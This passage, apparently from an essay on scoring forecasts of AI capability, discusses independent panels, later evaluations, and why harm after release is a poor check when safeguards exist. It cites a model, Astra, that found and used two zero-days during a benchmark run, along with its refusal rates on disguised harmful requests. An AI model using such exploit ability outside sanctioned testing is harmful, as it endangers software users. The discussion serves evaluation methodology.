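| Outsiders confirm what the model produced | They check only the successes they receive |
| A later evaluation measures the same capability | It may have the same faults as the earlier one |
| An independent panel reviews all the evidence | The panel may be wrong |
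| Observers record harm after release | Safeguards may have prevented it |

The expert-led tests of Astra served as a partial check on its benchmark scores. Astra also found and used two zero-days during one of OpenAI's benchmark runs, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers. If the maintainers confirm that the flaws are real and new, they will have independently verified part of the claim. But we can't tell from one confirmed success how many other products the model could attack, so the original question has to specify how many products it means.

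Respondents' estimates should be scored against the judgment of an independent panel. The panel should use evidence that includes new tests, and it shouldn't see the estimates. A company's later classification would be a poor substitute. OpenAI relied on its own evaluations when it decided that Astra had reached Critical, so a forecaster who believed those evaluations would seem accurate even if the evaluations were misleading.

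Harm after release is also a poor guide to whether an estimate of a model's capability was right, because safeguards can prevent harm. Astra refuses 91.5% of the disguised harmful requests in one of OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. If no major attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may have been smaller than OpenAI thought. A respondent who put the chance of the capability at 95% would be wrong only in the second case. Researchers should ask about capability and harm in separate questions, and say which safeguards the harm question assumes.

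It also helps to ask about outcomes that will be known soon. A regulator could estimate the chance that an independent team will reproduce a result within 90 days, or the score a model will get on a test that the evaluators haven't yet run. After a few years, she would have given enough estimates for a rough check of her calibration.

None of these substitutes works for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Researchers can only check whether a respondent's revision agrees with the likelihoods she gave. Agreement shows that she reasoned consistently, but her likelihoods could still be wrong. Good calibration on questions that are answered sooner would be some reason to trust her judgement about catastrophe, though she could be very good at predicting next month's test scores and still know little about catastrophes.
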